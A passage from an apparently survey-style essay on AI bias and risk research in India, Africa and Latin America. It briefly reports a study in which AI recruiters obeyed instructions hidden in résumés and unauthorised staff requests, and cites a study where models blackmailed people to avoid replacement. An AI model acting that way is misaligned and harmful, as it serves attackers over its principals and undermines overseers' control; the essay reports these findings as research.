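|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin man | 9.76 | 7.08 | 6.90 | 6.56 | 6.45 |
| Dalit man | 5.76 | 6.10 | 6.11 | 6.67 | 9.57 |
| Brahmin woman | 8.18 | 5.35 | 4.94 | 4.54 | 4.11 |
| Dalit woman | 4.19 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4.64 | 8.23 |

Most of the drop in ratings occurs as soon as the two castes differ. For a Brahmin man, a Kshatriya woman scores 2.68 points lower than a Brahmin woman, and a Dalit woman scores only another 0.63 points lower. Income has a much smaller effect. Female candidates in the lowest bracket score 0.27 points lower than those in the highest, and male candidates score 0.47 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings showed the steepest caste hierarchy, while a small version of Qwen made little distinction between castes. BharatGPT, a small model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

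These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asks how a match would look to someone from a traditional family. In a 2012 survey, only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. A model with no prejudice of its own could give the same answers by accurately predicting other people's prejudice. The ratings would still do harm if a matrimonial site used them to decide which profiles to show.

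Advice about money offers a cleaner test, since there is less reason for caste to affect the answer. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) uses 39,150 prompts in which Indian technology workers ask about salaries, raises, job offers or freelance prices. The prompts in each set differ only in one detail about a person, such as caste, religion, home region or disability. The paper measures the gap between two answers as their difference divided by their average, so salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees are 20 per cent apart.

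The average gap across nine models was 20.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest (8.1 per cent), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (11.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 (12.0). GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0 per cent, and Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest gap (37.9). The Sarvam and BharatGPT results are some evidence that building a model in India does not by itself remove such biases.

The 20.2 per cent gap is an average of every difference, whichever group comes out ahead, so random variation adds to it. It does not mean that Dalits, or any other group, lose a fifth of their pay. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). The highest average was only 0.34, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online. The rankings were more consistent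 than chance would produce, but a group that did badly in one prompt often did better in another.

For most models, salary figures differed most between cities and villages, and usually almost as much by disability. Some of the urban–rural gap may reflect real differences in local pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures for Jains and lower ones for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar figures across religions. All the prompts state the person's identity outright, which people asking for salary advice rarely do.

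*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tests whether AI models score résumés differently when the surname suggests a disadvantaged caste or tribe. The researchers put 80 different names on each test résumé and had four open-weight models score them. They found no significant difference between surnames they linked to Scheduled Castes or Tribes and other surnames, but individual scores could still differ a lot. After they removed two qualifications from a résumé, one model's score fell from 85 to 55 for "Pooja Nadar" but only from 85 to 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". In other cases, the name linked to the disadvantaged group scored higher.

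The way Roy and colleagues sorted surnames may have weakened this test. They count Nadar as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname, but Tamil Nadu lists the Nadars as a Backward Class. Earlier results for India also conflict. Roy and colleagues cite one study that found models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another, using interview transcripts, that found no significant effect.

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) gives evidence that language models can recognise caste from a name. GPT-4o could tell Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of India's parliament by name 91.5 per cent of the time, while always guessing "Scheduled Caste" would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. However, it may have recognised some of the politicians. Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate with less famous people, assigning the right caste category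 to 74 per cent of a sample from Bihar and 57 per cent of a sample of village heads.

The studies that found the largest effects named the caste in the prompt, while Roy and colleagues, who relied on surnames, found no overall effect. Perhaps models use caste mainly when the prompt names it. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so only an experiment that gave the same models the same task with and without the caste label could test this explanation.

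Image generators have similar problems. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) includes generated pictures of a Brahmin professor in a classroom and a Dalit professor outdoors with students on the ground. It also includes a Muslim bowler for the national cricket team wearing a skullcap and a Hindu bowler without one. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such images are.

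Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research on AI and the Global South, including their own, focuses on India and its neighbours. A finding about "Global South bias" may therefore be about caste and have little relevance to Bolivia or Ghana. But India is well studied only compared with other Southern countries, and the FAccT papers under-represented it relative to its population.

### Welfare, abuse and language

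Researchers know less about how automated systems affect Indians who never use a chatbot. Aadhaar links a number to each resident's fingerprints and iris scans, and many welfare offices and ration shops check it before providing benefits. The check can fail if manual work has worn down someone's fingerprints or the shop has lost its connection. About 800 million Indians receive subsidised food, so wrongly refusing 1 per cent of them would affect 8 million people. Supporters say the checks stop dealers from claiming rations for people who do not exist.

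Sambasivan and colleagues were more concerned with what happens after a mistake. One interviewee said that when a central server stops someone's welfare, people "don't know who to go to to fix the problem". Local officials used to help with such errors, but automated systems often bypass those officials. The poorest also tend to lack the documents that could prove a mistake. The interviews do not show how many people lose benefits this way, but they give a concrete example of the fear of exclusion that Vijayakumar found in scholarship on the Global South.

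The same interviews briefly cover the abuse of women, including online abuse, and companies' poor handling of complaints. When one person reported an assault in a taxi, for instance, the ride-hailing company's staff responded with hostile questions about the person's clothing.

Technology meant to protect women can endanger other people. Some safety apps let users mark places as dangerous, and interviewees thought the apps' mostly middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas, which could bring more police patrols there. A face-recognition system outside women's toilets, intended to detect men, could expose transgender people to violence.

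Language affects both who can use AI and how well researchers can test it. Only about a tenth of Indians understand English, according to Sambasivan and colleagues, and some 30 Indian languages have more than a million speakers each. A change of register can also affect test results. When Nair and colleagues switched from English to Hinglish, DeepSeek V3.2's average gap rose from 26.7 to 38.7 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent.

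A low bias score in a smaller language can be misleading, because the model may have failed to recognise the stereotype. *AmchiBias* (2026) covers stereotypes about people in Goa, in English and in Konkani, the main local language. It measures how often a model favours a stereotyped sentence over a matching one, so 50 per cent means no preference. On caste, five fairly small models scored between 53.5 and 67.3 per cent in English, but three of them scored only 43.6 to 51.5 per cent in Konkani. The researchers suggest that the models may not connect Konkani caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, with what they have learned about caste elsewhere.

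Translated tests need similar caution. *Lost in Translation* (2026) used reworded sentences to estimate how much wording alone changes a bias score. It warns that its results do not support calling any model fair or unfair in a particular language.

### Technical safety and alignment

Some researchers have developed tests for these concerns. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is an open set of tests for Indian languages and culture. Its bias test covers 13 categories, including caste, tribe and linguistic group, and adapts a well-known American method. A question might say that a Brahmin and a Dalit were waiting outside an office, then ask which was cleaner. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the information given. A second version supplies the missing fact, so that researchers can distinguish a model that relies on stereotypes from one with poor reading comprehension.

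*AMBEDKAR* (2025) is closer to alignment in the usual sense. The system is named after B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, and it uses that constitution to reduce bias as a language model generates text. Its test data cover six religions and 136 caste groups. Other work draws on older sources. Kush Varshney, for example, proposes using Hindu moral philosophy for alignment.

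Other work covers risks, such as security flaws, that are not particular to Indian society. In the second half of their study, Roy and colleagues tested whether people could manipulate an AI recruiter. Some instructions came from staff without the authority to waive a requirement, and others were hidden in the résumés. With no defences, the models followed about 65 per cent of the unauthorised staff requests and about 96 per cent of the hidden instructions. Telling the models what each user was allowed to do, and separating outside text from real instructions, could reduce these figures to 1 per cent and less than 6 per cent.

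Indian critics of the safety field do not necessarily reject its concerns either. Tattle, an Indian digital-safety group, argued in December 2025 that most of the literature comes from the Global North and is based on the mistaken assumption that safety means the same thing everywhere. But the group counts managing catastrophic risk as one of three main approaches to AI safety, alongside engineering and tests for social harms. It wants people in the Global South to draw up their own lists of risks, and asks whether models built elsewhere can be adapted to be safe in places their designers did not consider.

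### What the government treats as risk

The government published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November 2025, ahead of the AI summit in New Delhi. They present safety partly as a condition for growth, warning that without trust and safety measures, "societal and systemic risks" might hold back the adoption of AI. The seven principles, or sutras, include "People First", "Fairness & Equity" and "Innovation over Restraint". The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the preference for innovation among its key points.

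Amal Mohanty, a lead author of India's guidelines, told DW that they favour self-regulation and voluntary measures. They rely on existing information technology and data protection laws to deal with deepfakes and unauthorised use of data. Unlike the European Union, India has not attached strict legal duties to classes of risk.

New bodies are largely responsible for defining risk. According to the law firm JSA (2025), an expert committee will advise on emerging risks and how to classify them, while the AI Safety Institute assesses risks, tests systems and drafts standards. Each sector's regulators still handle enforcement.

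The institute takes up one of the scholars' main demands. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says that its research will use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Universities and companies carry out projects under the same government programme. A ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, lists the eight themes of the first round. They include bias mitigation, tools for auditing algorithms, and machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

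In the second round, the government chose five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three deal with deepfakes and other forgeries (Lokmat Times, *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*). Another concerns gender bias in language models for farming, and the fifth concerns tools that probe AI systems for security flaws. Better deepfake detection could help women whose faces appear in fake sexual images, although it would not by itself remove the images.

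The guidelines do less to address double standards and the lack of recourse. Their principles include fairness and accountability, but voluntary measures depend on developers' goodwill, which Sambasivan's interviewees doubted. Borrowers may be better protected than people on welfare, because the central bank is among the regulators expected to enforce the rules. A family that loses its rations through a matching error needs an official with the duty and the power to correct it, and a voluntary standard for developers does not provide one.

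## Which AI risks does African research emphasise?

African writing on AI often concerns dependence on foreign companies for software, cloud computing or jobs. It also covers surveillance, election interference, and people left out of databases. Unlike the Indonesian studies, some African research treats these concerns as part of AI safety.

Most of the evidence comes from policy papers, philosophical arguments and journalism. These show what prominent writers worry about, but not how often African papers discuss each risk.

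### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest list of risks. The white paper has 25 authors, seven of them at the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the Global Index on Responsible AI. Another author, Cecil Abungu, has argued elsewhere that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI.

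Segun and colleagues take their three categories from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, in which about a hundred experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI for an international group of governments. Malicious use means deliberate misuse, malfunction means harm from technical faults, and systemic risk means harm from AI's wider effects on society. The table compares the risks each document discusses under these categories.

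| Category | International report | African agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Surveillance and election interference, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, military AI, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls |
| Malfunction | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, bias |
| Systemic risk | Job losses, unequal research capacity, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy, copyright | Job losses, environmental damage |

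The African agenda thus uses the same risk categories as the frontier debate but puts different risks in them. The biggest difference is in loss of control. In the international report, the term means an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Segun and colleagues use it under malicious use, where their main worry is that militants who attack army bases in Nigeria and Mali could seize AI-enabled weapons. Humans would still control these weapons, but the army would have lost them to the militants.

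They do cite *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which models sometimes blackmailed people in simulated companies to avoid being replaced. But they cite it only to support a remark that current language models are unlikely to overcome problems such as factual errors and unreliable mathematics.

Surveillance is the first concern under malicious use, because many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists in Zimbabwe fear officials will misuse new cameras in Bulawayo. Other cases involve private criminals. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money, and abusers target women in politics and journalism with fake images.

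Foreign influence doesn't fit neatly into this category. Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through the building's cameras, which China denied. Spying is malicious, but a country can come to depend on Microsoft or Huawei for cloud computing without either company acting maliciously. The international report classifies such dependence as a systemic risk.

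Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite only a BBC article about misinformation on academic qualifications. They also say deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, but one of their two sources is about Facebook's algorithms.

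*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a court case over that war which also concerns how Facebook spread posts. In November 2021, gunmen killed the chemistry professor Meareg Amare outside his home, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. In the case, which was due back in court on 12 November 2026, his son and two other petitioners allege that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's owner, amplified hatred during the war. If they are right, an algorithm made threats more dangerous, and a deepfake detector would not have helped because people wrote them.

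The cases under malfunction and systemic risk are closer to those in the international report. Power cuts could take a medical AI system offline during a diagnosis. Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts 77 per cent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa, yet missed hate speech in Ethiopia. Chatbots threaten the call centres that Kenya and Ghana have worked to attract. A dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, though Segun and colleagues do not estimate how much of it comes from AI.

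### Who is working on these risks

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which used evidence collected between November 2021 and November 2023, so it omits later efforts such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy.

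In another respect, the figure rests on a loose standard, because a country could qualify through the work of its universities or charities even if its government did nothing. Kenya was the only country with evidence of official frameworks, government action and non-governmental work, and its framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI plan.

Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

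- a policy approach based on human rights, with legal safeguards for the people most exposed to harm;
- an African AI Safety Institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for AI-driven disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test locally built models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. That will be hard in Africa, which has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. But testing a model through its developer's online service takes far less computing power than training one, so access and money may be bigger obstacles.

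The early warning system would scan social media, messages and radio in real time and help authorities, journalists and community groups act quickly. A government that jails its critics could also use it to find them. Segun and colleagues mention that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts, but they propose no limits on what officials could do with the warnings.

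The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which member states' foreign ministers adopted in July 2024, includes technical safety standards among its 15 areas of action and calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security. It also calls for governments to regulate "advanced and complex AI Systems" and proposes an expert group on AI, peace and security, which the Union has since appointed. According to Segun and colleagues, the strategy's success depends on whether member states turn its principles into enforceable rules, and it offers few technical measures against the disinformation it warns about.

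Many African governments lack the means to adopt and use AI ethics policies. *AI Ethical Policy in Africa* (2025) draws on 300 publications and on 165 people who took part in interviews, focus groups, surveys and webinars. It lists limited understanding of AI and shortages of money, data, infrastructure and skills among the obstacles. In about 12 per cent of responses, people described the adoption and use of such policies as being at an initial stage. This figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the other respondents thought that policies were further along or did not exist.

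Tapo, Traoré and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Intelligence in Africa*, are much harsher about existing policy. They complain that outsiders dictate some national strategies, and that some meetings take place in hotels where local people could not afford a night. They also reject a single AI ethics for the whole continent. Their review of more than 400 articles on uses of AI in Africa found that most applications were still tests on small datasets.

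They also call it unethical to rank African countries by a single, evenly weighted average, which they say ignores data transparency and governments' concrete actions. More generally, they doubt that one number can sum up several goals, since different countries may do better on different goals. The ranking can then depend on the weights. Suppose one country scores 0.8 for its laws and 0.2 for enforcement, while another scores 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first country ranks higher, by 0.50 to 0.45. If enforcement counts for 60 per cent, the second ranks higher, by 0.48 to 0.44. The Global Index on Responsible AI has this problem too, although a country that scores higher on everything will rank higher whatever the weights.

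Ready-made guidelines may fit informal economies particularly badly. A principle such as transparency usually assumes a registered company, a written notice and a regulator who can check it. A market trader who borrows by phone may deal with none of these. Salami, whom Segun and colleagues cite, warns that AI credit scoring could shut such people out if it ignores informal business practices. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that many models of AI governance assume mature infrastructure, strong regulators and a domestic AI industry. Tapo and colleagues emphasise AI that understands spoken local languages, so that people who cannot read can use it. Such AI might also help them question a lender's decision.

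### The argument that AI is colonising Africa

The argument about dependence that African authors often cite is by Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. It has roughly these steps:

1. Colonial powers controlled other people's social, economic and political life for their own benefit.
2. Western technology companies control much of Africa's digital infrastructure and assume authority there without asking.
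3. These companies profit from Africans' data and debts, and much of the profit goes abroad.
4. Their products carry Western values and often suit African conditions badly.
5. Imported products hold back local ones, which deepens the dependence.
6. The companies' business model therefore repeats colonial exploitation by commercial means, and Africans should reject it.

Birhane's main example of assumed authority is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population of most of Africa. The company described the map as humanitarian help, which Birhane compares to colonisers' claims that they knew what Africans needed. Birhane also cites research on mammograms to show that a solution that works in one place may work less well in another. The scans do less to prevent deaths in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries, as breast cancer patients there tend to be younger, seek care later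 and have fewer treatments available.

The evidence on profits is less convincing. Birhane argues that lending apps keep poor people in debt and enrich foreign shareholders, and notes that two of Kenya's leading apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Birhane also cites the $620 million annual profit of Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company in which Britain's Vodafone controlled 40 per cent of the shares. But the Kenyan government owned another 35 per cent, and Safaricom earns money from calls and data as well as financial services. The profit figure doesn't show how much came from poor borrowers, or whether loans left them worse off.

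It is also hard to show that imports hold back local products. Birhane reports that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of its software. Imports may have prevented a local industry from growing, or Nigerians may import software because they lack the investment and engineers to produce enough themselves.

Birhane accepts that colonial rule and technology companies use different methods, but sees a similarity in their control of infrastructure and pursuit of wealth. A critic might still reject the comparison because colonial rule rested on violence, whereas people choose to use an app. How free that choice is depends on the alternatives. A Kenyan who can borrow from a bank or a savings group can refuse a lending app's terms more easily than someone with no other lender.

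Some of the harms Birhane describes could occur even if the systems were locally owned. Kenya planned a national biometric identity scheme that required a birth certificate and an existing identity card. Members of some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to get these papers, so the scheme could have left them without a legal identity. In Johannesburg, a private camera network tended to flag Black people, often manual labourers, for "unusual behaviour".

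Birhane does not reject AI in general, or even all Western AI. In the paper, she praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to diagnose disease in cassava plants, and argues that better data could expose inequality between men and women in Ethiopia. A later article, *Postcolonial Differentials in Algorithmic Bias* (2023), extends the comparison with colonialism to discrimination by biased algorithms.

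### Data work in Kenya

Some of the most concrete evidence for the comparison with colonialism comes from data work, the paid labelling, rating and moderation of material used to train and check AI systems. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that the American outsourcing company Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from Nairobi. By 2023, moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT were campaigning together over the psychological toll of the work.

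Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions in May 2022 (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*). Another 43 moderators went to court in March 2023. They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta, but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

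If a company owes no duty of care to people it never formally employed, injured workers can claim only from a contractor, which may have less money and little say over what the workers have to watch. Such a duty may make companies take more care, but it may also lead some to move the work to a country with weaker courts.

Workers' claims have multiplied. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a suit seeking an average of 120 million shillings for each moderator. One worker in that case accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who would not comply. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations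 and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

In a separate case, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers in general may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. Current moderators could use the ruling to bargain over pay or counselling, but it does not settle who should compensate their former colleagues.

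The Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. Atieno and colleagues found that Sama took its legal problem to the president. The jobs are also insecure. In April 2026, Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

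Lawsuits and journalism show that many workers report serious harm, but not how common that harm is. People who sue or talk to reporters may have suffered more than their colleagues, while others may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Segun and colleagues do not address this, because their section on labour covers jobs that AI may replace but not the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

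### Ubuntu as an ethics of AI

Many writers who want AI ethics to draw on African thought turn to Ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through other persons. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi argues that AI's development has relied on a Western view that rationality makes someone a person. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, in Mhlambi's alternative, people become persons through their relations with others. The Berkman Klein Center's 2020 summary of the paper describes the harms of automated decisions as, in essence, violations of this relational personhood.

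Ubuntu would also change how people build AI. In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" and that this was acceptable. Companies racing their competitors to develop AI would probably find such a process too slow.

*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an Afrika Techno Policy blog post that the University of Cape Town republished, argues that Ubuntu often adds little to the analysis. Authors typically list familiar problems such as bias and data colonialism, it argues, then praise solidarity and care without showing what anybody should do differently.

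Ubuntu emphasises relationships, which can change who has a say over private data. Suppose a borrower lets a lending app read a phone with 200 contacts. Under a simple rule of individual consent, the borrower's permission is enough. But the app also collects data about 200 people who agreed to nothing, and it may use that data to judge other borrowers. On a relational view, these people have a stake too, so a community or an elected body might decide whether lenders can collect contact lists at all. Some authors propose a data commons, which people would govern together as a shared resource. Feminist ethics also emphasises relationships and can lead to the same conclusion.

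Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whose work the blog post also discusses, apply Ubuntu to the environment. They treat damage from mining and electronic waste as a breach of obligations to nature, ancestors and future generations, as well as a regulatory failure. They warn that patriarchal versions of Ubuntu can marginalise women. This matters for a data commons, because a community's leaders might agree to share data that its women would rather keep private.

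Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that companies' motives for adopting AI may conflict with communal relationships and human dignity, which nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics value. On this account, AI threatens these values as well as the people who hold them.

### Is Ubuntu clear enough, and is it African?

In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) argues that Ubuntu is too vague to guide engineers or regulators. An engineer who learns that people become persons through others, for example, still doesn't know what to change in a credit-scoring model. Some scholars call Ubuntu a philosophy and others an ideology or a worldview, and its meaning has changed over time. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although communal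 life is central to Ubuntu.

Yilma also doubts that Ubuntu can represent a continent of 55 countries. Ubuntu's supporters acknowledge that it is most prominent in southern Africa, and accounts of "African ethics" often leave out about a dozen North African countries. Even in South Africa, Ubuntu appeared in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the final one.

Yilma examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. None mentions Ubuntu, and only Benin's seems to reflect it, in a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity. Even that link is doubtful, because the first four are also headings in the United Nations' 2030 development agenda, and much of the rest of the list resembles the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines worldwide.

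The African Union's AI strategy says that future ethics guidelines should "respect" values such as Ubuntu, but does not explain how. Yilma points out that this could require only that AI not damage such values, not that anyone build on them. An earlier white paper from the Union's development agency had proposed defining an African AI ethics, but the final strategy did not adopt this proposal.

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, grant that communal ethics is not unique to Africa and compare Ubuntu to the golden rule. They still think Ubuntu can help people put general principles into practice, and that using it would bring Africans into a discussion that has largely excluded them. For example, many guidelines protect a person's right to decide alone, while Gwagwa and colleagues suggest a kind of autonomy in which the community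 helps people to choose freely.

Defenders of Ubuntu can add that "fairness" is also vague, yet engineers use it by choosing a specific test. The contact-list case suggests how someone could do the same for Ubuntu. Yilma accepts that designers can build clearly defined values into technology, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone has defined Ubuntu clearly, and few have so far.

The absence of Ubuntu from national strategies is also weak evidence about what Africans value. Yilma notes that Mauritian officials modelled their strategy mainly on OECD countries, and that Ghana's strategy drew heavily on a blueprint funded by the German government. These texts may reflect whom the drafters consulted more than what their fellow citizens believe.

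The objection that Ubuntu cannot represent the whole continent is harder to answer, and it applies to other claims about "African" priorities. The African safety agenda has 25 authors, of whom 12 work at South African institutions, four at one Ghanaian university and four at universities in Britain or Luxembourg. That is only one paper, and there seems to be no good count of African AI ethics research by country and language. Tapo and colleagues describe a study of 2,761 papers from 54 African countries, but it covers machine learning in general.

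Yilma left out the strategies of Algeria and Senegal because they were available only in French, so the comparison cannot show whether either draws on local ideas. Segun and colleagues warn that AI products could also favour some languages over others, as companies could focus mostly on a few commercially attractive African languages and so create a new hierarchy among them.

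## Which AI risks does Latin American research emphasise?

Latin America's best-known research on AI treats the technology as part of a system of racial and economic power that began under colonial rule. The few reviews of the region's wider output suggest most researchers write about more ordinary subjects, such as transparency, regulation and the use of chatbots in universities. Very little work on catastrophic risk exists in Spanish.

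### The coloniality of power

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano developed the idea of the coloniality of power in the 1990s. He argued that European colonisers sorted the people of the Americas by race and divided work accordingly, forcing Indigenous and Black people to labour while Europeans earned wages or held office. The colonisers also treated European knowledge as valid everywhere and dismissed what other peoples knew. Most of the colonies became independent in the early nineteenth century, but local elites kept much of this order, which Quijano called "coloniality".

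Quijano's followers think that AI depends on hierarchies that colonial rule created, which is a stronger claim than Birhane's comparison between colonial powers and technology companies. If the stronger claim is right, AI should mostly harm the same groups that colonial rule harmed, even where no foreign company is involved.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) applies Quijano's theory to how companies produce AI. Muldoon and Wu argue that the industry exploits workers and extracts knowledge around the world, and that people overlook this because they see AI as universal and objective. For example, someone who sees a chatbot as neutral is unlikely to wonder who labelled its training data.

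Paola Ricaurte, of Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, extends the criticism to AI ethics. In *AI, Ethics, and Coloniality* (2024), she argues that ethical frameworks from powerful institutions are inadequate if they ignore inequalities of power, and that nobody should assume the Western values behind them are universal. Such frameworks can also miss harm far from where a system is designed. For example, a company could pass every fairness test in its own guidelines while paying its data workers abroad very little.

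### A review of colonial structures

Correa Lucero and Martens, who work at universities in Argentina and Ecuador, give the broadest summary of this school in *Colonial structures in AI* (2026). They reviewed literature on AI and power and identified recurring patterns, categories and concepts. The abstract doesn't give the number of works they read or their search method, so readers can't tell from the categories how common each concern is.

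They describe three basic forms of coloniality and three present-day versions. The definitions below follow common usage, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Category | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Coloniality of power | Hierarchies of race and labour that outlast colonial rule | Police cameras that misidentify Black people more often |
| Coloniality of knowledge | Treating European knowledge as the only valid kind | A chatbot that dismisses Indigenous farming methods |
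| Coloniality of being | Treating colonised people as less than fully human | Officials who test risky systems on people unable to refuse |
| Data colonialism | Taking people's data for profit, as colonisers took land and metals | A foreign app that sells its users' data |
| Labour coloniality | Leaving the worst-paid AI work to former colonies | Data labelling for a few cents a task |
| Digital feudalism | Depending on a few companies' platforms, as tenants depended on a lord's land | A school system that cannot leave one company's cloud |

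Correa Lucero and Martens conclude that AI is part of a Eurocentric and capitalist system, which is close to the assumption they began with. Their review starts from decolonial theory, and such a review will find decolonial themes. If an article described a foreign lending app that reads its users' contact lists, Correa Lucero and Martens would probably call this data colonialism, while a lawyer might call it a lack of consent and a fairness researcher might call it a source of bias. All three descriptions could be accurate. A review can test a theory only if the reviewers decide beforehand what would count against it, as Silva and Oduro did in their study of conference papers.

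They acknowledge that the literature they reviewed contains little empirical work on Indigenous knowledge. The gap is awkward because their school accuses others of ignoring such knowledge. They also say more about how AI reproduces old structures than about how communities resist.

Labour coloniality is among the risks with the most concrete evidence. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) covers data-labelling firms that recruited workers in Venezuela during its economic crisis. In Brazil, Grohmann and Fernandes Araújo interviewed people who worked for the data companies Appen and Lionbridge, and observed the workers' WhatsApp and Facebook groups. The workers had trouble proving their hours and used the groups to support one another. *Latin American Perspectives on Datafication and Artificial Intelligence* (Treré and Milan, 2021)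 introduces the journal issue that included the study.

These cases show bad conditions, but not that colonial history is the best explanation for them. Venezuela was one of the richest countries in Latin America in the 1970s, so its recent economic collapse seems a more direct reason why people there would label data for very low pay. A follower of Quijano could reply that colonial rule left Venezuela dependent on exporting raw materials, which made the collapse worse.

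### Is the decolonial school typical?

Coloniality is one of several approaches that critics of AI use. Treré and Milan also list feminist theory and "pluriversal" thinking, which holds that there are many valid ways of understanding and organising the world. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) argues for going beyond data colonialism and using older regional ideas, including dependency theory. Dependency theorists deny that poor countries are simply at an earlier stage of the path rich countries took. They might point out that a country could use more AI every year without becoming better able to build it.

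Some researchers in the school also criticise its work. *Decolonizing AI?* describes a failed design experiment that used Latin American contexts to try to change how people imagine AI. It draws lessons from the failure for later attempts.

Reviews that start from other questions give a different picture of the region's research. In 2024, Cunha and Ziviani, in *Análise Bibliométrica em Inteligência Artificial*, searched for the Portuguese phrase for "artificial intelligence" in SciELO, which indexes many Latin American journals, and Spell, a Brazilian database strong in business and administration. They found 144 articles in SciELO and 49 in Spell, then kept only those that explicitly discussed ethics or regulation. (The program they used to manage the articles could at first read only 93 of the 193 records. Without repairing the rest by hand, they would have lost more than half.)

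The most common topics in Cunha and Ziviani's study were transparency, explainability, regulation, bias and discrimination. The abstract also mentions law, health, privacy and accountability, but not coloniality or catastrophic risk. This is partly because Cunha and Ziviani were interested in how organisations use AI. They also accepted only articles in Portuguese or English, which excluded decolonial work in Spanish.

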